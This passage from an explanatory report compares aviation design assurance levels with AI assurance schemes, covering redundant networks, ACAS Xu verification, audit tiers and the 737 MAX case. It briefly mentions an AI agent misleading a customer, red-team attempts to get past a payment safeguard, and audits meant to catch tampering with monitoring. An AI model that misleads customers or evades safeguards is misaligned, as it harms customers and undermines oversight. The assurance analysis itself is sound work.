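Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made them less accurate. These were simple networks that got between 9% and 34% of their answers wrong, so the figures may not hold for a good landing system. A more widely applicable result is that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which removes much of the point of testing the networks separately.

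*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested five detectors of different designs on images from a driving simulator. The first detector made at least one mistake on 31% of the images, and all five made a mistake on 23%. The 23% figure overstates the overlap, since the detectors may have been wrong about different objects in the same image. Counted by object, the first detector's error rate was 19%, and all five shared errors on 4% of objects. If five detectors as good as the first failed independently, they would all be wrong on about 0.03% of objects. Pairs of detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on about 15% of objects, while the best pair of unlike designs shared errors on 7%.

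Diversity among redundant components helps, but much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Conventional programs also share faults. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), pairs of diverse programs reduced the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average in experiments. General-purpose language models also make correlated errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is stronger among more accurate models.

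Pairing a network with a check that works differently is more promising. The landing system that Durand and colleagues describe tests whether the detected corners form a plausible runway, checks for sudden jumps in position, and compares the result with satellite and radio guidance. But some tasks, possibly including reading a sign, have no independent source to compare with.

### Trying DAL D and DAL C

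Dmitriev and colleagues argued in 2021 that a network could meet every objective at DAL D under the existing standards. They proposed training the model at the system level and giving it to the software developers as a set of low-level requirements. The developers would write code that carries out the model's arithmetic and test it against ordinary written requirements. DAL D doesn't require developers to trace or review low-level requirements or to measure structural coverage, so the difficulty of doing these things for a network doesn't prevent compliance.

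The argument is sound for a fixed model trained in advance on labelled data. But it works because DAL D doesn't require anyone to examine the part of the software where the difficulties arise, so it can't be extended to DAL C unchanged.

The Runway Sign Classifier team added redundancy to reach DAL C. The intended system would warn the crew, or brake automatically, if the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. Two networks, developed by different people, examine the camera image separately. One is a YOLOv2 model built in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator; the other is a Faster R-CNN model built in Python and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator. A monitor compares the networks' sign classifications and bounding boxes, and blocks the output if they disagree. The team assigned DAL D to each network and DAL C to the whole system.

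They then examined 23 objectives, most of which apply at DAL C but not at DAL D:

| How the team addressed them | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Reviewing the requirements, testing the networks against them |
| Covered by tests of the model, not the final code | 4 | Checking that the code complies with low-level requirements |
| Justified by the architecture | 5 | Traceability, test coverage of low-level requirements, statement coverage |

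The team's detailed analysis ties only four objectives to the architecture. The fifth appears to be an analysis of how parts of the code depend on one another. The team said conventional methods could handle this analysis but left it out of the study.

Those four are the traceability and coverage objectives that a network can't usefully meet. The case for DAL C therefore depends on the two networks not making the same mistake, but the team didn't report how often they did. It measured how far their boxes diverged, and two networks can agree closely on a wrong answer. The monitor is also lenient. To keep the system available more than 95% of the time, the team set a threshold at which two boxes of equal size count as a match if they overlap by about half.

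All the images came from simulators, so the study doesn't show how either network would perform at a real airport. EASA would probably also reject the assignment of levels, because its later guidance forbids reducing the level of items inside an ML constituent. The study still shows how much ordinary assurance work carries over, but it leaves the hardest part of the DAL C case unproved.

### Proofs for small networks

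For some small networks, engineers can prove properties that hold for every input in a given range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original version looks up advice in very large tables, and researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the tables in much less memory. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the drone and another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

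In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They proved several properties and found inputs that violated others.

Such proofs are possible because each hidden neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the solver has to rule out large groups at once. Faster methods calculate a range that must contain the output, but they can't prove the property if that range is too wide.

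Input size is one obstacle to formally verifying a network that processes landing-camera images, since a one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers. Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that formal verifiers did not scale to real aerospace models. The MLEAP team found a year later that most provable properties were local. A local proof might show that no tiny change to one image's pixels alters the network's answer, but the next image would need its own proof. In May 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* still described formal analysis as not directly applicable to learned behaviour.

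The other obstacle is the specification. Engineers can state in numbers that an aircraft is straight ahead, and they can check a network's answer against the original ACAS Xu tables. Nobody can define every image of a runway in numbers, so a faster solver would not be enough to verify a network that recognizes runways.

Developers can also limit what they need to prove by adding a "safety net", a conventional fallback for cases the network can't handle reliably. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents this as a way to certify neural networks by design. A safety net suits ACAS Xu because the fallback can use part of the original tables. A vision system has no such tables, so its fallback would have to find the runway another way or hand control back to the pilot.

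## What have proposals for assuring AI outside aviation taken from the levels?

Proposals for assuring AI outside aviation have mostly taken the general principle that more dangerous systems need stronger evidence. Few seem to borrow explicitly from the levels themselves, and several AI schemes with similar-looking tiers base them on something other than the harm a failure could cause.

### Borrowing and resemblance

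The closest equivalents of the DAL are in industries that already had graded safety standards. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars. Standards bodies are now adding guidance on AI to this body of standards. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, lists one document on functional safety and AI in general and another on AI in road vehicles.

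*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites DO-178C and ISO 26262 as standards that can define how much rigour a given risk requires. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, has no such standard, and the paper points out that frontier developers must decide for themselves how much rigour is enough.

Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explicitly borrows DO-178C's rules on traceability and evidence, but not its five levels. Zietsman accepts that these rules break down for AI systems and applies them instead to the documents that govern those systems, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The document should state how to check each of its claims and list the changes that would make it out of date. This is workable because the text stays fixed even when the model's answers vary. But tracing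 is valuable in DO-178C because it links each requirement to code that carries it out, whereas a model may not follow even a complete system prompt.

### What the tiers measure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of leading AI companies. Of the proposals outside aviation, this one has the name most similar to Design Assurance Levels. An AAL expresses how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, whether good or bad, so an audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

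| AAL | Typical audit | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
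| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They suggest higher levels for risks that worry people more, but they set no rule linking severity to level. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, a problem largely left aside by DO-178C, which is designed to catch honest mistakes.

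*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also proposes four ratings, based on the assessors' access and the developer's compliance. The lowest means that the assessors couldn't see enough to judge. The worst-rated stage of the system's life cycle determines the overall rating. In aviation, engineers assign a DAL before development, whereas assessors give these ratings afterwards to report what they found.

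*R-BED* (2026) comes closer to the logic of the DAL. It grades individual safeguards on four cumulative levels: the safeguard exists (L0), someone has reviewed its design (L1), tests show that it meets a threshold fixed in advance (L2), and an independent party has verified the test evidence (L3). Claims about high-consequence risks can rely only on safeguards at L2 or above, and L3 is the expected level.

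Suppose the safeguard stops an AI system from making unauthorised payments, and the threshold for L2 is a failure rate of 1%. A team makes 100 independent attempts to get past it, and it blocks them all. By the 3/p rule for error-free tests, this shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. *R-BED* judges a safeguard by the pessimistic end of its measured range, so this one stays at L1. To reach L2, it would have to block about 300 attempts without letting any through.

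Other schemes start from what a model can do or what people use it for. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) depend mainly on a model's dangerous capabilities, such as how much it could help someone build a weapon. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats them as a scale of criticality from ASL-1 to ASL-5, with the systems of early 2025 at ASL-2. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead classifies most systems by intended use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants.

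The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) has no separate tiers for AI. Developers must demonstrate an AI component's performance with confidence that matches the risk of its failure. For military drones, scrutiny depends partly on the risk to the lives of people supporting the operation and people outside it. The Authority also encourages designers to make the AI component less critical, for example by adding a conventional monitor. EASA doesn't allow that kind of reduction inside an ML constituent.

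| Scheme | What sets the tier | What increases with it | Who checks | Can a tier forbid deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL | Severity of a malfunction | Objectives and independent checks | Developer and regulator | Not in itself, but EASA excludes machine learning at A and B |
| AAL | Confidence wanted in an audit | Access, time and monitoring | Independent auditors | No |
| *R-BED* ladder | Evidence that a safeguard works | Review, measurement, verification | Developer, then an independent party at L3 | No, but a weak safeguard can't support a high-consequence claim |
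| ASL | Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards against misuse and theft | Mainly Anthropic | Yes, under the original 2023 policy, until the safeguards were ready |
| EU AI Act | Intended use | Documentation, data controls and human oversight | Provider for most high-risk uses, an outside body for some | Yes, the top class is a ban |
| Military Aviation Authority notice | Risk from failure | Confidence in performance, technical scrutiny | The Authority | No fixed ban, but certified systems need its agreement on the assurance approach |

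The military notice is the most like the DAL of the AI schemes in the table, as expected from an aviation regulator. Anthropic's levels included a commitment to hold a model back, but the company wrote that commitment itself and can revise it. It has revised the policy several times since 2023.

### Do the levels fit other kinds of AI?

Assigning a DAL assumes that the function is fixed, that engineers can judge how severe its failure would be before they build it, and that the requirements define what counts as an error.

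A narrow classifier, such as a model that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, meets most of these conditions. Its function is fixed, and doctors can work out in advance how a missed case could harm a patient. That harm depends largely on whether a radiologist also reads every image. As with the runway detector, the requirements can't fully define the target, but experts can label examples and set an acceptable rate of missed cases.

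An agent, meaning a model that takes actions through software tools, is harder to classify even when it has only one job. If a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, the steps aren't fixed, and the agent could do anything that its access to email and payments allows. The severity of a failure therefore depends more on the agent's permissions than on its job description. If ordinary software limits refunds to $200 each and $5,000 a day, and blocks all other payments, the shop can calculate its largest direct loss. If the agent has full access to the company's bank account, assessing the refund job alone is a poor way to judge the danger. Written requirements can identify some errors, such as a refund that breaks the shop's policy, but they are less useful for deciding whether the agent misled a customer.

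Adelard finds a similar difficulty with AI in nuclear operations. The AI's expected behaviour is generally unspecified and its decision-making opaque, which makes hazard analysis very difficult. Adelard advises analysing the whole system before the AI component. This approach suits the refund agent, because the surrounding software limits what the agent can do.

All three assumptions fail for a general-purpose model with open-ended uses. Such a model has no single function, so there is no single severity to assess. Requirements also cannot fully define an error, because the same accurate explanation of a software flaw may help either a security tester or an attacker.

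Misuse is also not a failure condition, because the harm comes from a model that is working properly. Brundage and colleagues divide frontier risks into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI, and only unintended behaviour closely resembles a failure condition.

European legislators ran into this problem with the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft classed systems by use, but the final law added separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

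One reply is that a tier can apply to each deployment or dangerous capability instead of to the model. This reply is good but incomplete, and aviation does much the same, as the landing guidance example showed. A hospital could assess a triage tool built on a general-purpose model without settling how dangerous the model is in other uses.

Capability tiers help with misuse, because a developer can test whether a model could assist an attack before knowing who will use it. But moving up these tiers can change the whole argument for safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers an "inability argument" that a model cannot do serious harm because it isn't capable enough. Once a model is capable of serious harm, more evidence of the same kind won't help, and the developer has to argue that controls would contain it or that it is trustworthy. A developer moving from DAL C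 to DAL B adds checks but keeps much the same argument.

The two kinds of tier leave gaps even when used together. If an assistant is approved for drafting letters, staff may start asking it about drug doses, a use nobody assessed. Capability testing reveals only what the testers can draw out, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an AAL-1 audit can miss capabilities that take sophisticated methods to reveal. They also point out that a model can cause harm without being publicly deployed, for example if someone steals it.

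Assessing deployments one at a time also misses the risks they share. If ten thousand businesses each use the same model for a low-risk task, each may reasonably choose a low tier, yet one flaw could affect all of them at once. If the developer updates the model, all their assessments may be out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, but someone would have to notice when that happens.

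### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of a mistaken classification whose supporting analysis also fell out of date. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air steeply. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

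A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a false sensor reading had activated MCAS. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, each examined how Boeing and the FAA had assessed MCAS.

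According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing then had to show only that the supporting systems met the requirements for a major condition. The classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

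The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) adds that the design allowed pilots four seconds to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds. On the accident flights, the first movements lasted nine or ten seconds, enough for about 2.5 degrees. The JATR found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events.

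Boeing had tested pilots' response in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement and not the other effects of a false sensor reading, which on the accident flights included a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes before losing control. A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, but only after several MCAS activations. Pilots could therefore recover, but not as reliably or as promptly as the classification required.

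Boeing also used a favourable probability for a rarer part of the flight range, where it classed an MCAS failure as hazardous. It multiplied the system's failure probability by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the range, so the system's own failure probability could be about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁷. The JATR thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was intended for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

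Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds in 2016 after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The change gave MCAS more power to push the nose down in some conditions. Boeing reconsidered the hazard, and the NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator and the classification stayed the same. But the JATR found that Boeing never updated the written safety assessment for the low-speed version, because it considered high speed the critical case. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each.

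The NTSB concluded that Boeing had made its assumptions without adequately accounting for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The JATR concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents Boeing submitted, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

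A system wrongly given a low classification also gets less scrutiny, which can make the error harder to find. Boeing told the FAA early on that MCAS would rarely activate, so it didn't receive a detailed review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. JATR members recommended that manufacturers describe every functional change to the FAA as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard classification.
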